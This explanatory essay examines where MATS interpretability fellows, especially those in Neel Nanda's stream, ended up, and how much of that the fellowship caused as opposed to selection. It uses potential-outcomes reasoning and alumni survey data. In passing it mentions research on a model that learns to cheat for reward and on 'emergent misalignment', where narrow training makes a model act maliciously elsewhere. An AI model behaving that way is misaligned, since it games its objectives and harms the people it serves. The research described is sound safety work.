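# Where interpretability fellows went, and how much their fellowships caused

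## Interpretability fellowships and the question of what they caused

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a large language model until it predicts text well, without anyone writing its rules by hand. Those numbers reveal little about why the model gives a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the specific computations behind an answer.

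Sparse autoencoders are a good example, because fellows worked on them early. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time explains little. One hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a pattern of activity across many neurons for each concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few such patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern will have one meaning. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety that began in 2021-22, lists an early paper on the method among its fellows' projects.

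Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders has since cooled. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors at MATS, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had spent most of 2024 on them. He did not think he had learned much in the first half of that year. His current project description for MATS applicants covers both deep study of a model's internals and simply reading and editing the reasoning that a model writes out. The meaning of "interpretability" has therefore widened during the same years for which we would like to count the people who do it.

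In 2022 there were few places to learn interpretability. Anthropic had a team, and so did a handful of universities and nonprofits. Apollo Research, Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which all came to employ interpretability researchers, did not yet exist. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded and runs MATS, has said that without such a program a junior researcher in AI safety would apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that "a mentor responds to their emails". By 2025 the field had spread a good deal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), had authors at Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and Northeastern, among other places, and one of them gave MATS itself as his affiliation.

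### How a fellowship works

A mentored fellowship pays someone with technical ability and little or no record in the field to work for a few months on a real project under an established researcher. MATS is the main example, and its current procedure is typical enough to describe in full.

Applicants for the winter 2027 intake first sent MATS their background, some written answers and the names of two references, and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed this stage and wanted to do empirical research then took assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors then read the applications to their own "stream", the group of fellows led by a mentor or team of mentors. They often held interviews or set work tests, then ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS matched those rankings with the applicants' own. For summer 2026,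 MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers.

The main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, full time, mostly in Berkeley or London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and usually have a weekly meeting with a research manager, whose job is to unblock stalled projects. They write a research plan midway and present a poster at a symposium at the end. For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

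Fellows can then receive an extension of 6 to 12 months of funded research. MATS decides who gets it based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. About 75% of fellows continue, and the extension accounts for roughly 60% of fellows' total time in the program. Calling it "a three-month fellowship" therefore understates what most fellows receive. The fellows who stay longest have also passed two rounds of selection.

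Other programs follow a similar pattern. The Anthropic Fellows Program, where Anthropic's researchers mentor the fellows, has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Mechanistic interpretability is one of several research areas in the program.

### How large MATS is, and how much of it is interpretability

MATS has roughly doubled its intake since the winter of 2023-24, and in autumn 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three. In its first call for summer 2026 applications, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years, but in a follow-up post about the same intake it reported over 500 researchers since late 2021. The two totals may cover different groups. By August 2026, MATS put the figure at over 630.

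The interpretability share is harder to pin down, because MATS has never published it in the same form for long.

| Intake | Fellows | Interpretability share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 44% | Fellows' research |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 35% | Fellows' research, as planned beforehand |
| Winter 2025 | about 80 | no figure | |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 15% | 11 of 71 posters |
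| Winter 2026 | 87 | 31% | 17 of 54 posters |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | 24% | 8 of 34 empirical streams, without Nanda's |

Interpretability fell after 2024 because MATS deliberately cut it back for winter 2025 in favour of evaluations (testing models) and oversight and control (supervising models that may not be trustworthy). How far it fell is less certain. The poster counts, from the symposium pages that MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) published, are best read alongside another figure for winter 2023-24. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of that cohort's presentations "featured" interpretability, a looser test than being filed under it.

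The categorization is also rough. In summer 2025, a poster on probing and steering a model's internal activity to locate its representation of itself appeared under evaluations, while a poster on finding flaws in reward models through ordinary language-model prompting appeared under interpretability. The most recent figure, from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, counts streams rather than people and omits Nanda's stream.

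If posters are a good proxy for fellows, about 27 people in the winter 2026 cohort worked on interpretability, compared with about 28 two years earlier. The number barely changed because the program grew while interpretability's share of it fell.

### Program effect and selection effect

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This figure covers all its research areas, not just interpretability, and shows only where alumni went. It would be just as high if MATS had influenced no one but was very good at selecting people who were already headed into those fields.

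The program effect is the difference between what happened to a fellow and what would have happened to the same person without the program (the counterfactual). The selection effect is the part of the gap between fellows and other people that exists because the program admitted people who would have done better anyway.

Statisticians express this with "potential outcomes". Let D = 1 for a person who became a fellow and D = 0 for a rejected applicant. Let Y(1) be that person's outcome if they take part, and Y(0) the outcome if they do not, where an outcome of 1 means "working in the field at some fixed date" and 0 means "not". Everyone has both a Y(1) and a Y(0), but the world only ever reveals one of them. Finally, E[ … | D = 1] stands for the average over fellows and E[ … | D = 0] for the average over rejected applicants. Then:

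E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

= E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }

The top line is the observed gap. The first term below it is the program's average effect on the fellows. The part in braces is the selection effect, which is how much better the fellows would have done than the rejected applicants if neither group had taken part. These terms come from subtracting E[Y(0) | D = 1] from the observed gap and adding it back.

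Suppose 80 of 100 fellows in a hypothetical program end up in the field, 60 of the same 100 would have done so anyway, and 30 of 100 rejected applicants do. A naive comparison of fellows with rejected applicants gives a gap of 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. The program caused 80 − 60 = 20 of the 80 placements it could advertise, which accounts for 20 points of the gap. The other 60 − 30 = 30 points come from selection.

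A program can count the 80 and, with some effort, look up the 30, but nobody can observe the 60, because it depends on what fellows would have done without the program. The records would look the same if the true number were 30, in which case the program caused the whole gap, or 80, in which case it changed nobody's entry into the field.

Most programs have not published even the 30. The evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programs, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had published any comparison group. The programs that addressed the counterfactual asked participants to guess it. She also notes that 30% of respondents to a MATS alumni survey said they would have taken part without a stipend, and she argues that people that keen are the most likely to have entered the field without the program.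 This is suggestive but not decisive, since someone willing to work unpaid may still need a mentor. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, though it never released the results. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which covers an older and more open program, did try to judge which participants would have succeeded without the camp.

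### What a program can change

Placement rates track entry into the field, which is also the outcome in the worked example. A physicist who now studies language models but would have stayed in physics without a fellowship is a clear case of a fellowship causing entry.

MATS chiefly claims a different kind of effect. Kidd told Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to "accelerate talent into AI safety careers as fast as possible". Acceleration means that a person reaches the same career sooner, so whether a comparison with what would have happened otherwise detects it depends on when the comparison is made. Suppose a program moves every fellow's first job in the field from month 24 to month 12. At month 18, all the fellows would have jobs in the field because of the program. By month 36, they would have had those jobs anyway, so the comparison would show no effect even though each fellow gained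 a year. Kidd adds that the strongest applicants would presumably go somewhere better, such as straight into a job, if they could. That is a fair reason to think the fellowship beat their other options at the time, but the value of acceleration depends on how long they would otherwise have waited. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years, as Kidd does, will value a gain of twelve months highly.

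A fellowship may also make people better at research. This is perhaps the effect mentors care about most, and it is the hardest to isolate, because a fellow's papers contain the mentor's ideas as well as the fellow's. Fellowships also take up mentors' time. In winter 2023-24, 74% of the MATS mentors who answered a survey reported that mentoring competed with their existing projects, so some of the research that fellows produce replaces research their mentors would have done.

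The program may instead leave a fellow's ability unchanged and only bring them to employers' attention. Many mentors work for the organizations that hire. In one large joint stream for summer 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects to the fellows and then supervised them, and MATS told applicants that people from this stream often end up at those organizations. After watching someone work for three months, an employer knows far more about them than a CV would show. The fellow gets a job, and the employer may get a better match.

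A fellowship can help the fellow without adding a researcher to the field. This is called displacement, and it occurs when a fellow takes a post that a similarly good candidate would otherwise have filled. None of the 17 programs in the audit had published anything on displacement, understandably, since the evidence would have to come from employers. The amount of displacement depends on whether the field is short of posts or of suitable candidates. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programs in 2026 alone, while Kidd puts the entire field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. Neither number is specific to interpretability, but together they suggest that the field is crowded at the junior level. However, Kidd has also written that organizations struggle to grow even when they have money, and a fellow who fills a post that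 would otherwise have stayed empty displaces nobody. Displacement can also distort the arithmetic above. If a fellow takes a job that a rejected applicant would have had, the program has lowered the rejected applicants' success rate, and the gap between the groups overstates what the field gained.

A near-miss comparison is the most practical way to estimate the missing 60. It compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. Admission scores are noisy, so within a narrow enough range, which side someone lands on is largely luck, and the two groups should have nearly the same average Y(0). The selection effect then shrinks towards zero, and most of the remaining difference is program effect. This estimate applies only to fellows near the cutoff, and the strongest fellows may have gained more or less. Thomas-Walters proposes full-time work on AI safety 18 months after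 the decision as the main outcome, because anyone can check it from public profiles.

Small cohorts are a serious obstacle. With the invented rates from before and 30 people on each side of the line, an estimate of a true 20-point effect would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. With 100 on each side, the margin drops to about 12, which is why she would pool several programs. MATS is also harder to study because its mentors rank their own applicants, so there are many cutoffs instead of one. Some rejected applicants reapply, and MATS routinely admits people who have applied many times. Others join a different fellowship, so the comparison would measure MATS against the next best program. A small difference could then mean that fellowships in general do little or that several of them work equally well.

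Randomly choosing among the strongest applicants would avoid the problem of many cutoffs. Kidd objects that time is short and that pairing the best mentors with even slightly weaker fellows would be a real loss. This objection applies to a lottery but not to a near-miss comparison of past cohorts, which would not deprive anyone of a place and could start from application records the programs already hold.

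## Neel Nanda's fellows at MATS

Nanda's stream is the largest group of interpretability alumni that an outsider can identify. In each round of selection, some applicants also do several weeks of the same work as the fellows, narrowly miss a place and go no further with him. This makes his stream the most likely place to find a ready-made comparison group for interpretability fellowships.

By Nanda's own count in August 2025, he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven (14%) were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Two others (4%) were leading research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, used nearly the same figures when he interviewed Nanda that summer, but he described the seven less specifically, as doing "important work" at frontier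 companies.

The 50 are almost certainly the people who got into Nanda's main program. His list of fellows' backgrounds for his four most recent cohorts adds up to 33 people, and nine more reached his research phase in summer 2023. That leaves about eight for anything earlier, a plausible size for one cohort. The 50 therefore exclude the larger number who did only his preliminary phase. If each preliminary phase since winter 2023-24 had about 30 people, including them would raise the total to nearly 150, and the seven would be about 5% of it.

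In other ways the 14% is too low. Eight of the 50 were still in the program when Nanda counted, and 20 of the 33 recent fellows came to him as students or recent PhD graduates, so many had degrees to finish. His count also leaves out any alumni who do interpretability at Goodfire, Apollo Research or a university. In all, 41 of the 50 have no stated destination, and an unknown number of them are surely still in the field.

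This is the latest count of where his fellows went. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, the description of his stream for winter 2027, says he has worked with about 60 fellows, though another paragraph on the page still gives about 50 alumni. It has no new information about where they went.

### How Nanda chooses fellows

Nanda runs his own admissions in parallel with the rest of MATS. For the winter 2026 cohort, applicants picked an interpretability problem and spent about 12 hours on it, or 20 at most, with up to two more hours for an executive summary. They could study as long as they liked beforehand and use language models throughout. Nanda wanted to see a clearly explained hypothesis about a model, with evidence for and against it. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the process in other streams, quotes him as saying that his admissions rely heavily on a work task and involve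 no interviews.

The best 32 or so applicants then entered a paid, online, five-week "exploration phase". For three weeks they worked part time, reading papers, going to talks and trying projects of a few days together. They spent the last two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs, which largely decided who continued. About eight people went on to the 12-week research phase in Berkeley, where they again worked in pairs, this time to write a paper. Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week. Fellows often stayed on for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper or write a second.

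A smaller share of people now make it through the second cut. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* reported that 19 people completed the preliminary phase in the previous round and nine continued. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reported that Nanda accepted 30 in the next round and kept 10. Ha (2025) announced the same sizes for summer 2026 as for winter 2026 in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*.

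| Round | Exploration phase | Research phase | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Winter 2023-24 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Winter 2026 (planned) | about 32 | about 8 | 25% |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | about 32 | about 8 | 25% |

These tests are small versions of the job. Before the research phase begins, someone who has found out something new about a language model in 20 hours, and then done it again with a partner in two weeks, has shown much of what an interpretability team hires for. People willing to spend 12 unpaid hours on an interpretability problem are also unusually keen on interpretability. I expect the selection effect in this stream to be large for both reasons, though nobody has measured it. MATS analysed Nanda's admissions separately from other streams, and warned against making much of the result because the sample was small.

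### Five people and what they had done before

Arthur Conmy, the alumnus Nanda mentions most prominently, was already an interpretability researcher when he became a fellow. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in 2022. That year he and four colleagues released *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced how a small language model predicts which name should complete a sentence. In 2023 he was a MATS fellow, did independent research, and interned at the AI company Conjecture. By the end of that year he had joined Google DeepMind.

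Two of Conmy's papers from 2023 show how hard it is to divide the credit. He wrote *Copy Suppression*, a study of one component of a language model, with Nanda and others. Nanda was not an author of *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS selected as a "spotlight". An employer considering Conmy in late 2023 would have seen both papers, as well as the earlier work from Redwood. By August 2025 he was leading DeepMind's applied interpretability team, under Nanda. MATS's page *Arthur Conmy* now lists him at Anthropic.

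Joshua Engels had a similar start, as a PhD student working on mechanistic interpretability in Max Tegmark's group at MIT. His entry in dblp, a bibliographic database, lists papers on sparse autoencoders that he wrote with Tegmark and without Nanda. In his MATS project, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a concept off a model's internal activity. They tried it with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and data that differed from the training set. Tegmark and Nanda are both co-authors, so the paper can be credited to both the university and the fellowship. MATS's page on Engels lists his current job as research scientist at Google DeepMind.

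Wes Gurnee's career is better evidence that the program had an effect. MATS's *Wes Gurnee* places him in the winter 2022-23 cohort. He then finished his PhD at MIT and joined Anthropic's interpretability team. His doctorate was in operations research, the mathematics of optimization and decisions, under Dimitris Bertsimas. At MATS, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained classifiers on only a few neurons at a time to see how few neurons a model uses to store a concept. Bertsimas co-authored the resulting paper, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*.

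That method became a chapter of Gurnee's dissertation. *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* explains that it adapts optimal sparse classification to neural networks. Two other chapters are about the internals of language models. Another starts with equations for physical systems that change over time and gets to language models only at the end, which may hint at what the thesis would have contained without MATS. Gurnee would very likely have earned an MIT doctorate anyway. It is much less certain that his doctorate would have been in interpretability, which presumably mattered to an interpretability team at Anthropic. However, he might have found the subject by himself, since language models were attracting quantitative PhD students everywhere in 2023.

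Joseph Bloom had a degree in computational biology and statistics from the University of Melbourne. He did independent research on the internals of decision transformers (models that choose actions by predicting sequences) and co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. He now runs the model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute, so he is presumably one of the two team leads in Nanda's count. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* puts him in the winter 2023-24 cohort and says he used to maintain TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda created. His skills and interest were his own, but an independent researcher lacks colleagues, and Bloom has highlighted MATS's help with that. In a testimonial on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he calls the program the best way to "rapidly upskill and build a network in AI safety". MATS chose the quotation to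 attract applicants, so I give it somewhat less weight.

The fifth person came to Nanda from finance, after studying mathematics at Princeton and leading quantitative research at a cryptocurrency hedge fund. By December 2025, with Nanda and Engels as advisers, this researcher had built a setting in which a small open model learns to get reward by cheating, though nobody trains or prompts it to cheat, and had compared ways of preventing this. Someone with that background would probably not have produced this project without an adviser. But the project is too recent to count as a career, and it is more about training a model than explaining its internals.

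By June 2026, Conmy described his job as post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves, and interpretability as work he used to do. Engels also works on post-training now, though both still co-wrote interpretability papers that came out in 2026. A new count of alumni "doing interpretability at frontier labs" could therefore be lower than seven even if all seven still worked on safety at a lab.

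### Experienced fellows and beginners

Of the 33 fellows in Nanda's four cohorts up to summer 2025, 13 came from graduate study or a postdoc in machine learning, and three were independent researchers. The rest included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders, a neuroscientist and an entrepreneur. This is a wider mix than the careers above suggest. Fellows with famous employers don't represent the group well, because we know their names as a result of their success.

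The summer 2025 cohort (8.0) is the best evidence for training. Five of its eight fellows had little experience of mechanistic interpretability when they started. Nanda reported that halfway through the program some of them had helped explain "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code behaves maliciously in unrelated conversations. MIT Technology Review interviewed them about it. ML Anthology's list of Nanda's publications, *Nanda, Neel*, includes a paper on the same phenomenon by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others, published at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

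This is stronger evidence of a program effect for some outcomes than for others. A software engineer who has never done interpretability and stays in their job is unlikely to write a paper for a top interpretability audience within the year. Among beginners, Y(0) for that outcome must be close to zero, and nearly all of the observed success is program effect. Y(0) could be much higher for having a research career three years later. These five people had little background in interpretability, but they had beaten most of their rivals in a two-week sprint on it, and people who learn that quickly have other ways into the field.

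Learning interpretability outside the program has also become easier. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models are very good at "lowering barriers to entry to a field", and that anyone who tries to enter one without them is making a mistake. In 2022 a beginner had few tutorials and hardly anyone to ask, but by 2025 a model could explain a paper, set exercises on it and write most of the code. If the program helped beginners mainly by teaching them the basics, its effect on them has probably shrunk since the first cohorts.

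Nanda thinks he instead contributes by lending fellows "research taste", the judgement to pick a good problem, drop a dead end and design an experiment that rules out other explanations. Researchers take a long time to learn it because they may wait months to find out that a choice was bad, whereas an experienced supervisor can apply it in minutes. This would explain how even Conmy and Engels could benefit. Nanda reports that both say he added a fair amount of value, which is weak evidence because one of them was working for him at the time.

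By August 2025, Nanda had supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. He told applicants that the typical fellow publishes at least one such paper as a joint first author, though he cautioned that many of the papers were too new to have finished peer review. This is impressive for people who mostly stay less than a year, but pairs of fellows in his stream had already completed one successful project under competition and could build on the best of those projects.

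It is also unclear whether the credit belongs to MATS or to Nanda. He told 80,000 Hours that when people email him asking for mentorship, he points them to MATS because it is the main way he mentors. Few applicants, then, could realistically have arranged to work with him privately instead. But he also said that he finds supervising people "really fun" and that making 10 or 20 other researchers better multiplies his own impact, so he would surely have mentored somebody without MATS. MATS provides the housing and offices that let him mentor on this scale, and its own contribution is the mentoring he does beyond what he would have done without it.

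### Can the people Nanda turned away serve as a comparison group?

About 24 people leave after each exploration phase. On paper, they are far better controls than ordinary rejected applicants, because they did the same application task as the eight who continued, Nanda thought well enough of them to accept them, and they wanted to do interpretability at the same time. Nanda has also described his judgements of applicants' potential as "super noisy", and a near-miss comparison depends on that noise.

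The difficulty is that these 24 people also received a lot of help. In cohort 8.0, five people who did only the exploration phase found other MATS mentors through it. Nanda also helped eight to ten people, possibly including some of those five, write papers based on their sprints. If he also turned away about 24 people in that cohort, then 8 to 15 of them, a third to nearly two thirds, got substantial mentoring after he had cut them.

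More help has since become available. MATS notes that Conmy, who now has his own stream, interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda does not accept. Engels and Nanda supervised a project on how models pick up undesirable traits, which the fellows did largely during the exploration phase of the summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises those who leave after this phase a $4,800 stipend from AI Safety Support, a separate nonprofit, and encourages them to apply again. This is good for those people, but it leaves the comparison with few people whom the program did not help.

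Some of the damage is repairable. Suppose that the research phase raises everyone's chance of a research career by the same amount e, and that a share c of the people Nanda turns away get equivalent mentoring in another stream. Then

observed gap = e × (1 − c) + whatever selection effect remains

With five out of 24, c is about 0.21. A true effect of 20 percentage points would show up as a gap of about 16 points, and if the selection effect were negligible, dividing the gap by 0.79 would recover the 20. Dropping the five from the comparison would make matters worse. Other mentors chose them, so they were probably among the strongest of the 24, and without them the group would look weaker than it was, which would make the program look better.

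The eight to ten people with papers are harder to handle, because they got part of the treatment and nobody knows how much. I suspect that excluding them would also weaken a near-miss comparison. That comparison needs the people who came ninth to sixteenth in the sprint, who are the most likely to have had a project worth turning into a paper.

The groups are also small. With the same invented success rates as before, 80% against 60%, comparing eight fellows with 24 others gives a margin of error of about 34 percentage points either way. Pooling six such rounds would reduce it to about 14 points, but only by including all 24 others each time, even those who were far from getting a place. Candidates do the sprint in pairs, so two people's results often depend on the same project, which makes the real margins wider.

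A comparison at this line would in any case answer a narrower question than the one we started with. Both groups have done the exploration phase, so any benefit it gave both equally would cancel out, leaving only the effect of adding the research phase.

Comparing the applicants who just made the top 32 with those who just missed looks more promising to me. Those who missed got no stipend and no weeks of mentored work. Some still benefited from applying, since Nanda has heard from unsuccessful applicants who decided to pursue research because of the task. Some will also have joined other MATS streams, which open later in the same round. But this contamination should be milder, and the scores already exist. The main drawback is that people who only just make the top 32 rarely reach the final eight if the first score predicts the second at all. The comparison would therefore mostly measure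 the effect of the exploration phase, and we would learn little from it about people like Conmy.

For now, the only published measure of the exploration phase's value is participants' own estimates. Nanda reports that the median participant rates it as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as how they would otherwise have spent the time. Taken literally, the five-week phase was worth 7.5 to 12.5 weeks of the alternative, a gain of 2.5 to 7.5 weeks for the typical participant. This modest acceleration is probably believable for a short online course with little structure. But the ratings are guesses about the counterfactual by people who had just finished an intense and sociable month, and the median can't show whether a few of them gained years.

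### A mentor who also hires

Nanda leads a team at one of the labs where his alumni work, so his fellows have a route to a job that most other mentored researchers lack. They would have this route even if they learned nothing from him.

He came to that position partly by luck. He told 80,000 Hours that he had joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, and that the team's lead stepped down a few months later. Since then, more of his fellows have become his colleagues. A 2026 post by Engels about a paper involving DeepMind's interpretability team has Engels, Conmy, Nanda and Callum McDougall among its authors. McDougall wrote *Copy Suppression* with Conmy and Nanda in 2023. Later in 2026, Nanda's page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, carried a notice that DeepMind's wider safety and alignment team was hiring for several roles. Rohin Shah leads that team,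 so Nanda's opinion is not the only one that counts in hiring.

By the end of the research phase, Nanda has seen a fellow's work in an application task, a sprint and three months of weekly meetings, and an extension often follows. If he uses this knowledge to hire someone DeepMind would otherwise have overlooked, the fellowship has changed that person's career, even if they displaced another candidate and the field gained nobody.

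His double role also weakens the count of seven as evidence of the fellows' ability. When Nanda's own team hires an alumnus, the person judging their ability also selected them, trained them and co-authored their papers, whereas an unconnected lab judges independently. At least one of the seven, Conmy, was on his team in August 2025, and Nanda did not publish how the other six divided between labs. Gurnee's job at Anthropic, Bloom's at the UK AI Security Institute and Conmy's later move to Anthropic are better evidence in this respect.

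Even those employers may have relied on Nanda's word. He once worked at Anthropic, and interpretability is a small field in which his recommendation probably has a lot of influence. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, by a fellow who had no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a highly rated conference, advises people in that position to work on the project and earn a good reference instead of spending the time on job applications. The advice is for MATS fellows in general, but it applies more strongly in Nanda's stream because he is so well known, and it suggests that beginners gain the most from this route. An employer could judge Conmy by his papers in 2023, but might have had to rely mostly on the mentor's reference when considering a former trader or software engineer.

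## The MATS alumni surveys of 2024 and 2025

Nanda's fellows are a small and unusual group, but MATS also surveyed alumni across all its research areas in 2024 and 2025, asking where they worked and how the program had helped. Neither survey has separate results for interpretability. About a fifth of final projects in the summer 2023 cohort, the most recent in the first survey, involved mechanistic interpretability, so most respondents probably worked on something else.

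### Where respondents worked in 2024

MATS sent the first survey to alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. It collected answers in early to mid 2024 and published them that autumn. Seventy-two alumni replied, or 46% of the total, which implies there were about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD.

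Of the 72, 49% (35 people) were working or interning on AI alignment or control. Another 29% (21 people) were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two and reports that 78% were in the field.

The 78% is best read as the share of respondents who had stayed in the field, since only 49% had found a position in it. Independent researchers usually live on short grants and have no employer, and some alumni disliked working this way. One called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had applied for AI safety positions for years, found short-term grants too stressful and had begun to doubt whether continuing would do much good. Others seem to have chosen independent work, including one who had about ten project ideas to pursue alone. The survey doesn't show how many of the 21 independent researchers wanted a job and couldn't get one, but 39% of all respondents thought job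 recommendations would help them.

One respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful. MATS first published this figure as five people (7%) and later corrected it. Two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023-24, so they were outside the group the survey covered. Two of the other three had first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Adding those two back would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%. MATS rejected that figure because several other alumni had also answered late, and adding only the ones who had chosen capabilities would be misleading.

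The correction is reasonable, but respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as capabilities work. Two of the three eligible people worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third supported safety-related startups at an incubator, which few people would call capabilities research. MATS also told a reader that alumni on the safety teams of large AI companies generally chose the alignment category and that some also chose capabilities.

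### The alumni who did not answer

About 85 alumni did not reply, and the survey says nothing about what they were doing. Let q be the share of them who were in the field, counting independent researchers. The share of all alumni in the field is then

(56 + 85q) / 157 ≈ 0.36 + 0.54q

The true share was between 36%, if none of the 85 non-respondents were in the field, and 90%, if all of them were. The survey can't narrow this range without some assumption about the non-respondents. The range's width, 54 percentage points, equals the non-response rate, so surveying twice as many people at the same response rate would not narrow it.

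The true share is very unlikely to be at either end of the range. If half of the alumni who didn't respond were in the field, the overall share was 63%. People who have left the field have less reason to respond, which suggests that q was below the respondents' 78%. But alumni busy with a new job at a frontier lab may not respond either.

Public career records would settle most of this. MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, because the information was usually public, and would share the results separately. It has since claimed that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security. If that rate also held in 2024 for alumni of the first four programs, q would have been about 82%, and alumni who didn't respond to the survey would have been at least as likely as respondents to be in the field. This check is rough because the 80% figure includes two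 more cohorts and describes a later date.

The survey looks less reliable on capabilities work. MATS's longer-running career data later showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. At that ratio, there would have been about four respondents in capabilities jobs alongside the 35 in alignment jobs, but the survey found one. Some of the difference may have arisen after 2024, as the labs grew and alumni changed jobs. But alumni working on capabilities might also have been reluctant to tell a program that exists to make AI safer.

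For these four cohorts, then, the survey alone leaves even the placements uncertain, as well as the counterfactual.

### What alumni credited to MATS

MATS also asked respondents how the program had contributed to their jobs and publications. It reported the answers as percentages, without saying how many people it had asked each question. Since MATS, 54% of respondents (39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. During or since the program, 68% (49 people) had published alignment research. These were probably the groups asked, since all the percentages below correspond to whole numbers of people out of 39 or 49.

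| Outcome | Answer | Share | Likely number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in hiring | MATS did not contribute | 8% | 3 of 39 |
| Progress in hiring | MATS increased research or technical skills | 49% | 19 of 39 |
| Progress in hiring | MATS provided legible career capital | 38% | 15 of 39 |
| Publication | "Possibly" or "probably" would not have happened | 78% | 38 of 49 |
| Publication | Came more than 6 months sooner | 10% | 5 of 49 |
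| Publication | Came 1 to 6 months sooner | 14% | 7 of 49 |
| Publication | Was of "much higher" quality | 8% | 4 of 49 |

"Legible career capital" means achievements and credentials that an employer can easily recognize. Of the people who gave details of their applications, 64% had accepted a job, which would be 25 people if all 39 gave details.

Only about three people went through a hiring process and thought the program had done nothing for them, which is encouraging for MATS. But contributing to a success is much easier than causing it. If a mentor's reference raised a candidate's chance of an offer from 85% to 90%, the candidate would be right to say that MATS had contributed, but would very probably have got the job anyway. Applicants also saw only their own side of the hiring. If an application wasn't rejected because a mentor spoke privately to the hiring manager, the applicant may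 never learn of it and may credit their own skill.

The publication answers come closer to the counterfactual, because MATS asked whether the work would have existed at all. But the published figure of 78% (38 of 49 people) combines "possibly" with "probably". Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication would not have happened, and "probably" means 75%. Then MATS would have caused the publications of about 10 of the 49 people if all 38 had answered "possibly", and about 28 if they had all answered "probably".

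The publication alumni had in mind was most often a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers share early results (22 of the 49 people, or 45%). A post about a project that a fellow began with a MATS mentor would not exist without MATS, but the fellow might still have written something equally good about another project. The survey question did not cover that possibility.

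Kidd describes acceleration as the program's main goal, but only about 12 of the 49 alumni reported that MATS had brought a publication forward by a month or more. This is limited evidence against the program, because alumni who believed a paper would never have been written without MATS had no later date to compare it with. Publications are also a poor guide to careers, and respondents could report faster career progress only in an open question about other outcomes. Some used that question to credit MATS with organizations they had founded, including Apollo Research and Timaeus.

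#### Mentors and peers

Alumni valued their peers at least as highly as mentorship. 82% called their peers either the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Through MATS, 63% had found a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, but 15% had made none of the kinds of connection that MATS asked about.

The value fellows get from their peers is easier to credit to MATS than to any one mentor, because MATS brings the fellows together. But in summer 2023, 61% of fellows reported that at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. Alumni gave lower ratings to mentors who had little time or little mentoring experience. The mentors they rated highest included several safety researchers at large AI companies.

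#### Negative effects

MATS also asked whether the program had harmed any of the outcomes that alumni reported. Many answered no, and MATS published a selection of the other replies without counting them. One person said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took a lot of time away from research, and another said they would otherwise have spent longer learning to code. A PhD student said that leaving for a while to do unrelated work had slightly hurt their relationship with their supervisor.

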